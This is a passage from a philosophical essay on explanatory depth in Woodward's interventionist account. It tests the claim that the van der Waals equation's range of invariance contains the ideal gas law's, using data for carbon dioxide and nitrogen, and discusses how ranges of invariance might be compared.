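The account is about other possible states of the same system, so we should read the Mars row as the time the same stone would have taken to fall if the planet beneath it had had the mass and radius of Mars. Changing the planet's mass is a change in background conditions for Galileo's law, but an intervention on an explanans variable for Newton's formula. Treating a background condition as an explicit variable is, for Hitchcock and Woodward, "perhaps, the most fundamental way" in which one generalization can be deeper than another, because to explain something is to show what it depends on.

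One intermediate step is to replace Galileo's constant with a variable a for the local acceleration and write h = ½at². This equation gives the right time on Mars once we supply the Martian value of a, but we cannot use it to work out how a would change if the planet were heavier. Newton's formula lets us work that out, though it still leaves air resistance among the background conditions.

### Conditions written into the antecedent

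A simpler way to protect Galileo's law is to write the conditions into it. The amended law is that if a body falls a short distance on a planet with the Earth's mass and radius, then h = 4.9t². The drop on Mars is no longer an exception, because the amended law does not apply to it. Hitchcock and Woodward reply in a footnote that this does not help. The amended law mentions mass and radius, but it gives no fall time for any other mass or radius, so it is not invariant under testing interventions on them. The premise that men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant had the same defect, since it did not cover men who stop taking them.

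A vague clause such as "other things being equal" helps even less. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, roughly, that "Other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" is a law if some further condition, together with being an F, would guarantee being a G. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* reports Woodward's 2002 objection that this counts far too many claims as laws. A charged object in a suitable electric field will accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, so Fodor's proposal would make it a law that, other things being equal, all charged objects accelerate at that rate. The paper instead suggests calling a causal claim a law when it is invariant under a sufficiently wide range of interventions, but concedes that there is no clear point at which a range becomes wide enough.

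### The Hardy-Weinberg law

The other example that Hitchcock and Woodward give comes from population genetics. Suppose that a gene has two variants, or alleles, A and a, with frequencies p and q in one generation. Each individual has two copies of the gene. The Hardy-Weinberg law gives the frequency of each combination in the next generation:

> AA: p²
>
> Aa: 2pq
>
> aa: q²

If q is 0.2, then 64 percent of the next generation will be AA, 32 percent Aa and 4 percent aa. This holds only if mating is random, there is no migration into or out of the population, there is no mutation, and no combination gives its bearers an advantage in survival or reproduction. These are all background conditions, because the law contains only p and q.

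Population geneticists have equations that turn such conditions into variables. Woodward considers a population in which natural selection works against aa individuals, while AA and Aa individuals do equally well. Let s be the fraction by which selection reduces the reproductive success of aa individuals. The change in q over one generation is:

> Δq = −spq²/(1 − sq²)

If s is 0.5, q falls from 0.2 to about 0.184, and about 3.4 percent of the next generation is aa. If s is 1, meaning that no aa individual survives to reproduce, q falls to about 0.167, and the share of aa is about 2.8 percent. The Hardy-Weinberg law gives 4 percent in every case. When s is zero, q does not change and the new equation agrees with the Hardy-Weinberg law, just as Newton's formula agrees with Galileo's law for low drops on Earth.

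We can also use the equation to see what would *not* have made a difference. As long as selection continues and nothing counteracts it, the a allele will eventually disappear whatever the values of q and s, though both affect how quickly this happens.

### Stability without additional variables

Hitchcock and Woodward's argument that less sensitive generalizations contain more of the relevant variables has two parts. The first is that a generalization sensitive to background conditions has left out something on which the outcome depends, which is close to true by definition. The second is that a generalization is insensitive because it already contains many of the relevant variables. This is doubtful, because some systems compensate for disturbances.

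Consider a heated room. It is 0°C outside and 20°C inside. Each kilowatt of heating keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than the air outside. A thermostat controls the heater, which can deliver up to 3 kilowatts. The dial D is set to 20, so the heater is running at a power P of 2 kilowatts. We could explain the room's temperature Y by either of these generalizations:

> Y = 10P
>
> Y = D

If it had been 10°C outside, the thermostat would have reduced the heating to 1 kilowatt and the room would have stayed at 20°C. The heater equation wrongly gives 10°C for the room, while the dial equation still gives 20°C. With the dial at 20, the dial equation holds for any outside temperature from −10 to 20°C, but the heater equation holds only if it is 0°C outside. The dial equation is therefore much less sensitive to the weather, even though both equations have a single explanans variable and neither mentions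 the weather.

A defender of the reduction could answer that a deeper generalization is available. If T is the outside temperature, then Y = T + 10P, and the thermostat sets P to (D − T)/10 as long as this is between 0 and 3 kilowatts. From these two equations, we can work out what would happen if the thermostat broke and see why the weather normally makes no difference. They do explain more, in the way Hitchcock and Woodward describe. But the question was why the dial equation is less sensitive than the heater equation, and the reason is the thermostat, not an extra variable in the dial equation.

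It is less clear whether the dial equation also gives a *deeper* explanation. On this day, both equations hold for room temperatures from 0 to 30°C, so the account seems to give no reason to rank one above the other. Anyone who prefers the dial equation because it still holds when the weather changes must regard insensitivity as a virtue in its own right.

Mendel's law of segregation is a real example of a generalization that is insensitive to some background conditions without having variables for them. According to the law, half of an organism's sperm or egg cells carry one of its two copies of a gene, and half carry the other. There are exceptions, in which an allele gets into more than half of these cells. The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that natural selection produced the even split and could have produced a different pattern. Woodward accepts this, but argues that in many populations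 that follow the law, a change in the frequency of an allele or in the fitness of its bearers would not by itself disrupt the split. The law has no variable for frequency or fitness, but it still holds under these changes because the process that sorts the copies into cells does not depend on them.

### Breadth and guidance

In papers from 2006 and 2010, Woodward developed a separate notion, stability, for invariance under changes in background conditions. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo explain in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (2018) that a causal claim is more stable the more background circumstances it holds in, and that Woodward gives particular weight to circumstances we regard as salient or important.

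The paper argues that this notion combines two different virtues, breadth and guidance. One claim is *broader* than another if it holds in all the background circumstances where the other holds, and in additional ones. Pregnancy sometimes causes a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, but only by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "Thrombosis causes pulmonary embolisms" is broader than "Pregnancy causes pulmonary embolisms".

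Both claims cite a single cause, so here too the greater stability does not come from adding variables. We can use the pregnancy claim to answer questions about what would have happened without the pregnancy, and the thrombosis claim for questions about what would have happened without the clot. Neither set of questions contains the other. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that Hitchcock and Woodward's account has no room for breadth as a virtue.

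*Guidance* means making explicit the conditions that a causal claim requires. High levels of low-density cholesterol are a major risk factor for heart disease, while high levels of high-density cholesterol are largely harmless. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" holds in the same circumstances as "High levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", but a doctor can learn only from the first claim which kind of cholesterol to worry about.

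Blanchard and colleagues identify guidance with what Hitchcock and Woodward regard as the most fundamental way of deepening an explanation, which is to make explicit a factor that another generalization leaves out. The two overlap but are not quite the same. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and some of its bearers take up bungee-jumping. Blanchard and colleagues count "Where bungee-jumping is available, the gene causes bungee-jumping" as more guiding than the same claim without the condition. But this only adds a condition to the antecedent, which Hitchcock and Woodward reject in a footnote as a way of gaining invariance. The claim does not cover places where bungee-jumping is unavailable. If we added that the gene has no such effect there, availability would become a variable with two values, and we could use the claim to answer new what-if questions. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account,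 then, guidance adds depth only when the condition enters as a variable.

The two virtues also serve different purposes. Someone who wants to reduce embolisms in a population needs a broad claim, such as the one about thrombosis. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular pregnant patient is at risk needs to know when pregnancy leads to embolisms. Sometimes the virtues conflict. Suppose a treatment usually works for patients with one variant of a gene, but cures some patients with another variant and harms others, and nobody can tell in advance which. The claim that the treatment works for patients with the first variant is safer to act on, but it leaves out the patients with the second variant whom the treatment would have cured.

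The distinction also affects what we gain by learning a mechanism. Woodward has argued that the later links in a causal chain are usually more stable than the whole chain, as with thrombosis, and that this is one reason to look for mechanisms. Blanchard and colleagues agree, but think it cannot be the only reason. For example, one neuron signals to another by releasing a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other side. The chemical hardly ever reaches the gap in any other way, so the later links are not noticeably broader than the whole chain. We mainly learn from the mechanism how the signal can fail, such as when a drug already occupies the receptors.

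### Whether people prefer stable causal claims

In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) used three online experiments to test whether stability affects people's judgements when the average strength of a cause stays the same. They measured strength as how often the effect occurs with the cause minus how often it occurs without it. If 70 percent of animals that eat a plant fall ill and 30 percent of the others do, the strength is 0.4.

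In the first experiment, 182 participants played scientists on a fictional planet. In one scenario, lizard-like animals called zelmos ate plants called yonas, which seemed to give them sore antennas. The participants saw separate results for zelmos that drank salty water and those that drank fresh water. In the stable version, the strength of the relationship between eating yonas and soreness was about 0.4 in both groups. In the unstable version, it was above 0.8 with salty water and close to zero with fresh water, so the average was again about 0.4. The participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with causal or explanatory statements that did not mention the water, such as "For zelmos, eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore".

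Agreement was lower in the unstable version, and the difference accounted for 48 percent of the variance remaining after setting aside the other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.478, p < .001). The researchers had expected stability to matter more for explanatory statements than for causal ones, but found no such difference. This limits what the result shows about depth. Participants also judged only whether to accept a claim, not which of two acceptable explanations was deeper.

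Participants might simply have disliked a claim that held for only half of the animals. The second experiment, with 393 participants, therefore had the required condition hold for 30, 50 or 70 percent of the population. Agreement was again lower for unstable relationships (partial eta squared 0.172), and the researchers found no reliable sign that the condition's frequency mattered. But to keep the average the same, they had to make the effect stronger where the condition was rarer (0.97 at 30 percent and 0.44 at 70 percent). This could have hidden an effect of frequency, though they report that a further study ruled that out.

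These experiments do not separate breadth from guidance. Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that the unqualified claim about zelmos is defective in both respects, since it holds in few circumstances and does not specify which. Another group of participants rated claims that did specify the water. When the plant worked only with salty water, these participants agreed more with the claim about zelmos that drank salty water than with the one about zelmos that drank fresh water. This shows that they could use the condition when the claim included it, but it does not show how much of the original penalty was due to leaving it out.

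In the third experiment, 201 participants read a realistic report about folate, a B vitamin. In the report, average bone density after a year was twice as high in people who took folate as in people who took a placebo. In the stable version, this was true of people with either of two variants of a gene. In the unstable version, folate helped only people with one of the variants, which half of the population had. Participants who read the stable version agreed more strongly that folate increases bone density, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). They were also more willing to consider taking it themselves (d = 0.42), although they did not know which variant they had. They were not significantly more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial. The result is less certain because another 119 people were excluded for failing a memory check.

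Vasilyeva and colleagues infer that people regard stable relationships as better guides to action even when the expected benefit is the same. But the expected benefit is the same only if each further gain in bone density is worth as much as the one before. In the unstable version, the average doubles only if bone density triples in half the people. Someone who cares more about reaching a healthy density than about exceeding it has good reason to prefer a sure doubling to an even chance of tripling or no change. The difference in willingness to take folate may reflect caution about risk as well as a preference for stable causes.

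## The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation

The ideal gas law explains the pressure in a heated container of thin gas, but it fails when the gas is dense. Hitchcock and Woodward claim that the van der Waals equation is invariant under a wider range of interventions and is therefore more explanatory. Part II gives this example only one sentence, but Woodward had argued in 2000 that the van der Waals equation's range of invariance contains that of the ideal gas law. Because chemists have measured gases very precisely, we can check whether it does. Woodward gives no numbers, so the calculations below are new.

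### What the second equation adds

For one mole of gas, with V as the volume of that mole, the ideal gas law is:

> P = RT/V

The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published his equation in 1873. It is usually written in the first of these forms, and solving for the pressure gives the second:

> (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT
>
> P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constants a and b differ from gas to gas. Molecules take up room, which leaves less space for the others to move in. The constant b is this lost volume, and it depends on the diameter of the molecules. Subtracting it from V raises the pressure. Molecules also attract each other at a distance, which weakens their impact on the walls. The constant a measures this attraction, and the term a/V² lowers the pressure. When V is very large, both corrections become negligible and the two equations agree.

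A common way to set a and b is to make the equation reproduce the gas's critical temperature, above which no pressure will condense it into a liquid, and the pressure at the critical point. For carbon dioxide these are 304.1 kelvin and 73.8 bar (a bar is 100 kilopascals, about atmospheric pressure). With volumes in litres and pressures in bars, this gives a = 3.66 and b = 0.0428. The same method gives a = 1.37 and b = 0.0386 for nitrogen.

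### The argument from containment

Woodward's argument has two premises about any given gas:

1. The van der Waals equation holds in all the circumstances in which the ideal gas law holds.
2. It also holds in some circumstances in which the ideal gas law fails, roughly those in which the attraction between molecules matters and the molecules take up an appreciable share of the volume.

The range of the ideal gas law is therefore a proper part of the range of the van der Waals equation. The wider range lets us answer more what-if questions, including some about the change from gas to liquid. As with the car's gas pedal, we can compare the two ranges without measuring them, because one contains the other. But the argument works only if the first premise is true without exception. If there were even one state in which only the ideal gas law held, the van der Waals equation's range would not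 contain the ideal gas law's.

### Carbon dioxide at 315 kelvin

The second premise is easy to confirm. Span and Wagner (1996), in *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, fitted a long equation to the available measurements and tabulated the densities it gives. They estimate these densities are accurate to within 0.05 percent at ordinary temperatures and pressures up to 300 bar. The later paper *P-ρ-T Data for Carbon Dioxide from (310 to 450) K* covers higher pressures, and its measurements differ from the equation by at most 0.1 percent.

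The table compares the real pressure at 315 kelvin (42°C) with the pressure each equation gives, using the volume of a mole calculated from Span and Wagner's densities. In the third row, for example, RT is 26.19 and V is 0.395. The ideal gas law gives 26.19/0.395, or about 66.3 bar. The van der Waals equation gives 74.3 bar for the first term and subtracts 23.4 for the second, which leaves 50.9.

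| Volume (litres per mole) | Real pressure (bar) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.508 | 10 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.754 | 30 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| 0.395 | 50 | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| 0.229 | 70 | 114 | 70.9 |
| 0.168 | 80 | 155 | 79.7 |
| 0.0751 | 100 | 349 | 164 |
| 0.0574 | 150 | 456 | 688 |
| 0.0446 | 500 | 587 | about 12,800 |

The van der Waals equation is never wrong by more than 2 percent down to 0.168 litres per mole, while the error of the ideal gas law grows from 4 percent to 94 percent. At a tolerance of 5 percent, the ideal gas law holds down to about 2.2 litres per mole, and the van der Waals equation still holds when the gas is 13 times as dense. If a piston squeezed this gas from 2.5 litres per mole to 0.2, the van der Waals equation would give a good answer about what would happen and the ideal gas law a very bad one.

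In the last three rows, where the carbon dioxide is about as dense as a liquid, both equations fail, and in the last two the van der Waals equation does much worse than the ideal gas law. Its b is too large at these densities, so V − b becomes tiny and the first term becomes very large.

Between 500 and 750 bar, the real pressure rises above the pressure the ideal gas law predicts, so the law is exactly right somewhere near 600 bar. The van der Waals equation gives tens of thousands of bars there, an error outside any tolerance anyone would accept. The ideal gas law therefore holds in a state where the van der Waals equation does not, so the first premise, taken literally, is false of carbon dioxide.

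Still, this agreement looks like a coincidence. If we compress the gas from 0.0446 to 0.0419 litres, the real pressure rises by 250 bar, while the ideal gas law predicts a rise of about 39. The law is therefore badly wrong about how the pressure responds to volume, even where it gets the pressure right. If the neighbourhood condition that excluded the Goodmanized law of free fall were repaired to allow for a tolerance, it would exclude the ideal gas law here too. Woodward could fairly say that he meant only the connected region of thin gas in which people use the law.

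### Nitrogen at its Boyle temperature

A more serious counterexample comes from inside that region. Chemists describe how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law by a series called the virial expansion:

> PV = RT(1 + B/V + C/V² + ...)

B and C are the second and third virial coefficients, and both depend on temperature. B matters most in a fairly thin gas. It is negative at low temperatures, where attraction between molecules dominates, and positive at high temperatures, where their size does. At one temperature in between, the Boyle temperature, the two effects cancel and B is zero. A real gas at that temperature follows the ideal gas law closely up to fairly high pressures.

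*Pressure-Volume-Temperature Relationships of Gases* (Levelt Sengers, Klein and Gallagher, 1971) puts the Boyle temperature of nitrogen at 327.22 kelvin, or 54°C. In the van der Waals equation, the second virial coefficient is b − a/(RT), which for nitrogen is −11.6 cubic centimetres per mole at 327 kelvin and reaches zero only at 426 kelvin. The equation therefore makes an unnecessary correction at 327 kelvin. The "real" pressures in the next table come from virial coefficients in the same work, and the errors of the two equations are in brackets.

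| Temperature (K) | Volume (litres per mole) | Real pressure (bar) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 16.06 | 16.63 (+3.5%) | 15.93 (−0.8%) |
| 300 | 1 | 24.86 | 24.94 (+0.3%) | 24.58 (−1.1%) |
| 327 | 1 | 27.24 | 27.21 (−0.1%) | 26.93 (−1.1%) |
| 327 | 0.7 | 38.98 | 38.87 (−0.3%) | 38.35 (−1.6%) |
| 327 | 0.5 | 54.72 | 54.41 (−0.6%) | 53.50 (−2.2%) |

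At a tolerance of 1 percent, only the van der Waals equation holds in the first row and only the ideal gas law holds in the others, so neither range contains the other. The errors in the third row are close to the tolerance, and Levelt Sengers and colleagues warn that laboratories often disagree by up to 1.5 cubic centimetres per mole in B and by up to 30 percent in C. But at 0.7 litres, a disagreement of that size would shift the value for the real pressure by only about 0.3 percent, too little to change the result.

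According to the tabulated values of B, the ideal gas law is more accurate than the van der Waals equation for low-density nitrogen not only at 327 kelvin but at all temperatures from about 271 to 426 kelvin, which includes almost any room temperature.

Whether the table contradicts containment depends on the tolerance. At 5 percent, both equations hold in every row, which is consistent with containment. At half a percent, the van der Waals equation fails in all five rows, while the ideal gas law holds in three. Woodward's claim that one range is a proper part of the other is therefore false of nitrogen at a tolerance of 1 percent or half a percent.

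### Whether better constants would help

A defender might attribute the van der Waals equation's errors to the constants. Fitting a and b to nitrogen's virial coefficients between 280 and 400 kelvin gives roughly a = 1.40 and b = 0.0511. The equation is then within 0.6 percent of the real pressure in every row of the table. It is less accurate than the ideal gas law only very near the Boyle temperature, and only by trivial amounts.

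But the new constants give a critical temperature of about 98 kelvin, when the real one is 126. In the van der Waals equation, the Boyle temperature is 27/8, or 3.375, times the critical temperature, whatever a and b are. For real nitrogen the ratio is about 2.6, so no single pair of constants can give both temperatures correctly. Adjusting the constants to fit warm nitrogen makes the equation less accurate for nitrogen that is about to condense. Woodward describes a and b as constants characteristic of each gas. If he means one pair for all purposes, he has to give up either the containment at 327 kelvin or some of the equation's accuracy about phase transitions, which he cites as a further advantage.

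### Pressures and changes in pressure

A better defence is that a what-if question can be about how much the pressure would change, rather than what it would be. Hitchcock and Woodward state their test for the plant equation in terms of changes. Suppose a mole of nitrogen fills a litre at 327 kelvin and we heat it to 360. The real pressure rises by 2.86 bar. The van der Waals equation gives a rise of 2.84 and the ideal gas law a rise of 2.73, so the van der Waals equation is clearly better at predicting the change, even though it gave the worse value for the pressure in the same state.

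The effects of molecular size and attraction cancel only at the Boyle temperature. As the gas warms above it, size comes to matter more than attraction, and the pressure rises faster than in an ideal gas. The ideal gas law includes neither factor, so it doesn't predict this.

For changes of volume, though, the ideal gas law can be more accurate than the van der Waals equation. If we compress the gas from 1 litre to 0.5 litres at a constant 327 kelvin, the real pressure rises by 27.5 bar. The ideal gas law gives a rise of 27.2 bar and the van der Waals equation 26.6. Asking about changes therefore removes only part of the problem, because the van der Waals equation's range of invariance still does not contain that of the ideal gas law.

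### Condensation

The ideal gas law does not allow for condensation. It implies that compressing a gas at a constant temperature always produces a denser gas at a higher pressure. But carbon dioxide held at 287.4 kelvin (14°C) begins to turn into liquid at 50 bar. The pressure then stays at 50 bar while the volume of a mole shrinks from 0.281 to 0.053 litres, and it rises again only when all the carbon dioxide is liquid.

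At this temperature, the van der Waals equation gives a curve with a loop. As the volume decreases, the pressure rises to 61 bar at 0.174 litres, falls to 52 bar at 0.100 litres and then rises steeply. Between those two volumes, compressing the fluid would lower its pressure. No uniform fluid could remain in that state, because any small compression would make it collapse further.

James Clerk Maxwell supplied the standard remedy in 1875. It replaces the loop with a horizontal line that cuts off equal areas of the loop above and below it. The line's height is the pressure at which liquid and vapour can coexist. For carbon dioxide at 287.4 kelvin, the construction gives a condensation pressure of about 59 bar, compared with the real value of 50, and a liquid volume of 0.087 litres per mole, about 60 percent too large.

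The Maxwell construction rests on a thermodynamic condition for equilibrium between the two phases, which is separate from the van der Waals equation. The equation explains condensation only together with this condition. Woodward says only that we can use the equation to explain various phenomena connected with phase transitions, which is compatible with this. But the equation by itself gives wrong pressures throughout the loop, so we should not count the states inside the loop as part of its own range.

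The critical point provides a further test. At that point the curve is momentarily flat, and both its slope and its curvature are zero. Working this out for the van der Waals equation gives:

> V = 3b, T = 8a/(27Rb), P = a/(27b²)
>
> PV/(RT) = 3/8 = 0.375

The constants cancel, so the last ratio should be 0.375 for every gas. The measured value is about 0.27 for carbon dioxide, 0.29 for nitrogen and 0.23 for water. An ideal gas would have a ratio of 1, so the van der Waals equation is much closer. But no choice of a and b can bring its ratio within 25 percent of the measured value for any of these substances.

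The van der Waals equation's success with condensation is mostly qualitative. We can use it to tell whether a gas would condense if it were colder, and to explain why cooling matters. Below a certain temperature, the attraction between molecules is strong enough to hold them together. Whether a gas would condense is a what-if question with a coarser explanandum variable, liquid or gas instead of a pressure in bars. The ideal gas law always implies that the gas would remain a gas, which is wrong whenever it would in fact condense.

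### Constants or variables

So far a and b have been fixed numbers, like the coefficients in the plant equation, and the only explanans variables have been temperature and volume. If a and b are treated this way, any gain in depth is of the second kind on Hitchcock and Woodward's list, a wider range of invariance for variables that both equations contain.

We could also treat a and b as variables. The van der Waals equation would then make explicit the strength of the attraction between molecules and the size of the molecules, which are background conditions for the ideal gas law. This would be the seventh kind of gain, as in the step from Galileo's law to Newton's.

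If the container in the third row of the first table, at 315 kelvin and 0.395 litres per mole, had held nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, the real pressure would have been about 66.5 bar instead of 50. With nitrogen's constants, the van der Waals equation gives 64.7 bar. The ideal gas law gives 66.3, which is closer, but it gives 66.3 for carbon dioxide as well, so we cannot use it to explain why the pressure would have been higher. In the van der Waals equation, the pressure rises by about 14 bar, against a real rise of about 16.5, mostly because nitrogen molecules attract each other much less strongly.

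Whether replacing the gas counts as an intervention depends on what we take the individual to be, because Woodward requires that an intervention change the value of a variable for the same individual. He doubts that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten, so a variable with "raven" and "kitten" as values would not allow interventions. Turning carbon dioxide into nitrogen seems to raise the same problem if the individual is this particular quantity of carbon dioxide. The problem does not arise if the individual is the container and its contents, since we can pump out one gas and let in another, or mix the two in any proportion. The second choice seems natural here, because we want to explain the pressure on the container's walls. Even so, changing the gas alters a and b together, and it may be impossible to change one while leaving the other exactly as it was.

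The distinction also affects how we rank Span and Wagner's equation for carbon dioxide. It covers temperatures from the coldest at which the liquid exists up to 1,100 kelvin, and pressures up to 8,000 bar. For interventions on temperature and volume, it does far better than the van der Waals equation. But Span and Wagner fitted its terms to measurements of one substance, and it has no variables for attraction or molecular size, so we cannot use it to work out what nitrogen would have done in the same container. If we treat a and b in the van der Waals equation as variables, neither equation's range contains the other's.

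### Which quantity explains which

Woodward says we can use the van der Waals equation to find what would happen to any one of P, V and T if the others changed. This is algebraically correct, but the apparatus determines which quantity depends on which, as in his own example of the heated gas.

For a gas in a rigid container, the ideal gas law can be rearranged as T = PV/R, which is just as accurate as P = RT/V. But if the amount of gas is fixed, we can raise the pressure only by heating the gas. Heating changes the temperature directly rather than through the pressure, so it violates condition M3 and is not an intervention on the pressure with respect to the temperature. T = PV/R therefore explains nothing in this setting. If the gas is in a cylinder with a piston that moves freely, the weight on the piston fixes the pressure, a surrounding bath fixes the temperature, and the volume becomes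 the explanandum variable.

The choice of explanandum variable can even reverse the ranking of the two equations. At 315 kelvin and 150 bar, a mole of carbon dioxide occupies 0.0574 litres. If the volume is fixed and we want to explain the pressure, the ideal gas law gives three times the real value and the van der Waals equation gives 4.6 times. If the pressure is fixed and we want to explain the volume, the ideal gas law gives 0.175 litres, again three times the real value, while the van der Waals equation gives 0.077 litres, a third too large. A dense fluid is hard to compress, so a moderate error in volume corresponds to a large error in pressure.

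Below the critical temperature, the second arrangement has a different problem, because the van der Waals equation can allow three volumes at the same pressure and temperature. For carbon dioxide at 287.4 kelvin, this happens at any pressure between about 52.5 and 61.4 bar. The equation then does not express volume as a function of pressure and temperature, and the canonical form of explanation requires a function. Maxwell's construction is again needed to determine which volume is the stable one.

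### What remains of the claim

Woodward's second premise holds in every case tested here. For carbon dioxide, the van der Waals equation remains accurate at densities where the ideal gas law is wrong by a factor of nearly two. The first premise holds only if pressure is the variable being explained, the fluid is well below liquid density, and the tolerance is a few percent. Within those limits, all the states calculated above are consistent with containment. At a tolerance of 1 percent, nitrogen in an ordinary warm room is a counterexample to the first premise.

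The ideal gas law does well for the pressure of warm nitrogen because two effects it leaves out, molecular attraction and molecular size, happen to cancel there. The van der Waals equation includes both effects and implies that there should be a temperature at which they cancel, although it puts that temperature about 100 kelvin too high. It would therefore be odd to conclude that the ideal gas law explains the pressure more deeply. The best case for the van der Waals equation is that it makes explicit how pressure depends on attraction and molecular size, which gives it an advantage even in states where its predicted pressures are slightly less accurate.

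## What makes one range wider than another

For nitrogen at a tolerance of 1 percent, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation have different ranges of invariance, and neither range contains the other. Hitchcock and Woodward rank explanations by the width of these ranges, so they need either a definition of "wider" that covers such cases or a reason to leave them unranked.

### Containment and its gaps

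In a 1997 passage that Imbert quotes, Woodward wrote that we can compare depth just by comparing the sizes of ranges. In 2000 he conceded that comparing ranges by whether one contains another yields "only a partial ordering", which ranks some pairs of generalizations but not others.

Suppose two equations describe how a plant's height depends on the number of days between waterings, with the same amount of water each time. The plant actually gets water every three days. Equation A holds for gaps of 1 to 4 days and equation B for gaps of 2 to 7 days, so neither range contains the other. We need A to work out how tall the plant would have grown with daily watering, and B to work out its height with weekly watering.

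The containment test leaves A and B unranked rather than equally deep. Suppose someone extends A so that it holds for gaps of up to 5 days. The extended equation has a wider range than A, so if A and B were equally deep, it would have to be deeper than B. But its range still doesn't contain B's, because it fails for gaps of 6 or 7 days, so the test doesn't rank it above B.

The comparisons are also only ordinal, as Woodward says. An equation C that held for gaps of 1 to 7 days would have a wider range than both A and B. We can't tell from containment whether C improves more on A or on B, or whether 1 to 7 days is a wide range in any absolute sense.

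Woodward also warns against confusing containment with logical strength. The conjunction of Mendel's law of segregation and Galileo's law of falling bodies entails Mendel's law and is not entailed by it, but the conjunction is not invariant under a wider range of interventions than Mendel's law.

Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, accepts that containment ranks generalizations by how they can be used to answer what-if questions, but argues that this ranking measures only predictive power. Suppose two equations relating W to Z fit the same 50 observations. Both also correctly predict W if an intervention sets Z to a 51st value, but only one does so for a 52nd. That equation explains the original observations more deeply on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, but Marcellesi says its only advantage is one more correct prediction.

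Hitchcock and Woodward could accept most of this. The predictions in question are about interventions, unlike predictions of storms from barometer readings. Marcellesi calls predictions about interventions "causal prediction" to mark this difference, but he doubts that they amount to explanation. His argument will persuade mainly those who already deny that we explain something by answering what-if questions about it. It doesn't show that the account ranks any pair of generalizations wrongly.

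### Counting interventions

Perhaps the wider range is simply the one with more interventions in it. Marcellesi had examined this reading in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, which he presented at a congress in Montréal in June 2012. He argued as follows:

1. The interventions that matter are all the conceptually possible ones, whether or not anybody carries them out.
2. Possibilities are dense. For any possible intervention, there are others as similar to it as we like. (Marcellesi cites David Lewis for this assumption.)
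3. A generalization that holds under one intervention therefore also holds under infinitely many others that are almost the same.
4. Every explanatory generalization is therefore invariant under infinitely many interventions, so their number cannot be what makes one generalization deeper than another.

The third step holds even for the Goodmanized law of free fall, which is exactly right only at isolated heights, if slightly different movements count as different interventions. Interventions can differ in how they set the height as well as in the height they produce, and there are infinitely many ways to lift a stone to exactly 10 metres. Marcellesi defends this way of counting as the only one that fits the account.

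Another way to compare ranges is to count the values that interventions produce. This would work for a gear stick, which has only a few positions, but it fails for continuous quantities such as the time between waterings. We can pair each gap of t days in A's range, which runs from 1 to 4, with a gap of 2t − 1 days in C's, which runs from 1 to 7. Every value in either range then has exactly one partner in the other, so A and C cover equally many values. Counting would therefore rank them as equally deep, even though C's range contains A's, which is the clearest kind of difference in depth.

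Marcellesi's argument therefore seems right, but it refutes only the counting interpretation. The containment test involves no counting, and Marcellesi wrote in 2016 that depth depends on which answers to what-if questions a generalization entails, not on how many.

### Measuring interventions

We measure a field by its area, not by counting the points in it, and we might measure ranges in a similar way. The obvious measure for a single variable is the length of the interval, but length depends on how we express the variable. The growers could just as well have recorded the number of waterings in four weeks, and the interval could then have a different length.

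| Equation | Days between waterings | Length in days | Waterings in four weeks | Length in waterings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 3 | 7 to 28 | 21 |
| B | 2 to 7 | 5 | 4 to 14 | 10 |

B has the wider range when measured in days, but A has the wider range when measured in waterings. The interventions are the same in both cases, and nothing about the plant favours one way of recording them. With several variables, one equation may tolerate large changes in water and another large changes in temperature. To say which has the wider range, we then need some rate for converting litres into degrees.

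Another option is to weight interventions by how likely they are. The measure would then no longer depend on how we express the variable, but it would depend on what people happen to do. If gardeners everywhere installed sprinklers that ran daily, A would become deeper than B, even though the plants and both equations had not changed. Changes in the Moon's mass would also get almost no weight, even though Newton's explanation of the tides covers them.

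A different account of depth might avoid the problem, but Imbert's (2012) does not. Imbert proposes to evaluate an explanation by how large a domain of circumstances would, according to the explanation, leave the outcome *unchanged*. For the plant, these would be the circumstances in which it still reached 70 centimetres. We would still have to decide how to measure the domain.

A measure would rank A and B, then, but only because somebody had chosen it, and a different choice could reverse the result.

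### Haavelmo's autonomy

Haavelmo left this choice open when he defined a similar notion in a 1944 monograph. In *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, Hoover (2012) says the monograph is widely regarded as the foundation document of modern econometrics, the statistical study of economic relationships.

In Haavelmo's gas pedal example, speed tests on a flat, dry road might establish a very accurate relation between pedal pressure and maximum speed. A driver could use it to keep to a given speed. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to spend time measuring this relation, because it does not explain the car's inner mechanism and may break down as soon as any working part changes. Woodward adds that a slope, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs would also disrupt it. Haavelmo said such a relation has little *autonomy*, because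 it holds only as long as many other relations hold.

To define degrees of autonomy, he considered a class S of possible structures of the economy, one or another of which would approximately describe it in any practically conceivable situation. Let W_A be the structures in S that satisfy a relation A, and let m be a measure on subclasses of S:

> A is more autonomous the larger m(W_A) is compared with m(S)

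Haavelmo required that m never be negative, that m(S) be positive, and that a subclass have a measure at least as great as that of any subclass it contains. He said that m could represent "size", "importance" or "credibility". These are three different things, and as Woodward notes, Haavelmo did not explain how to determine any of them.

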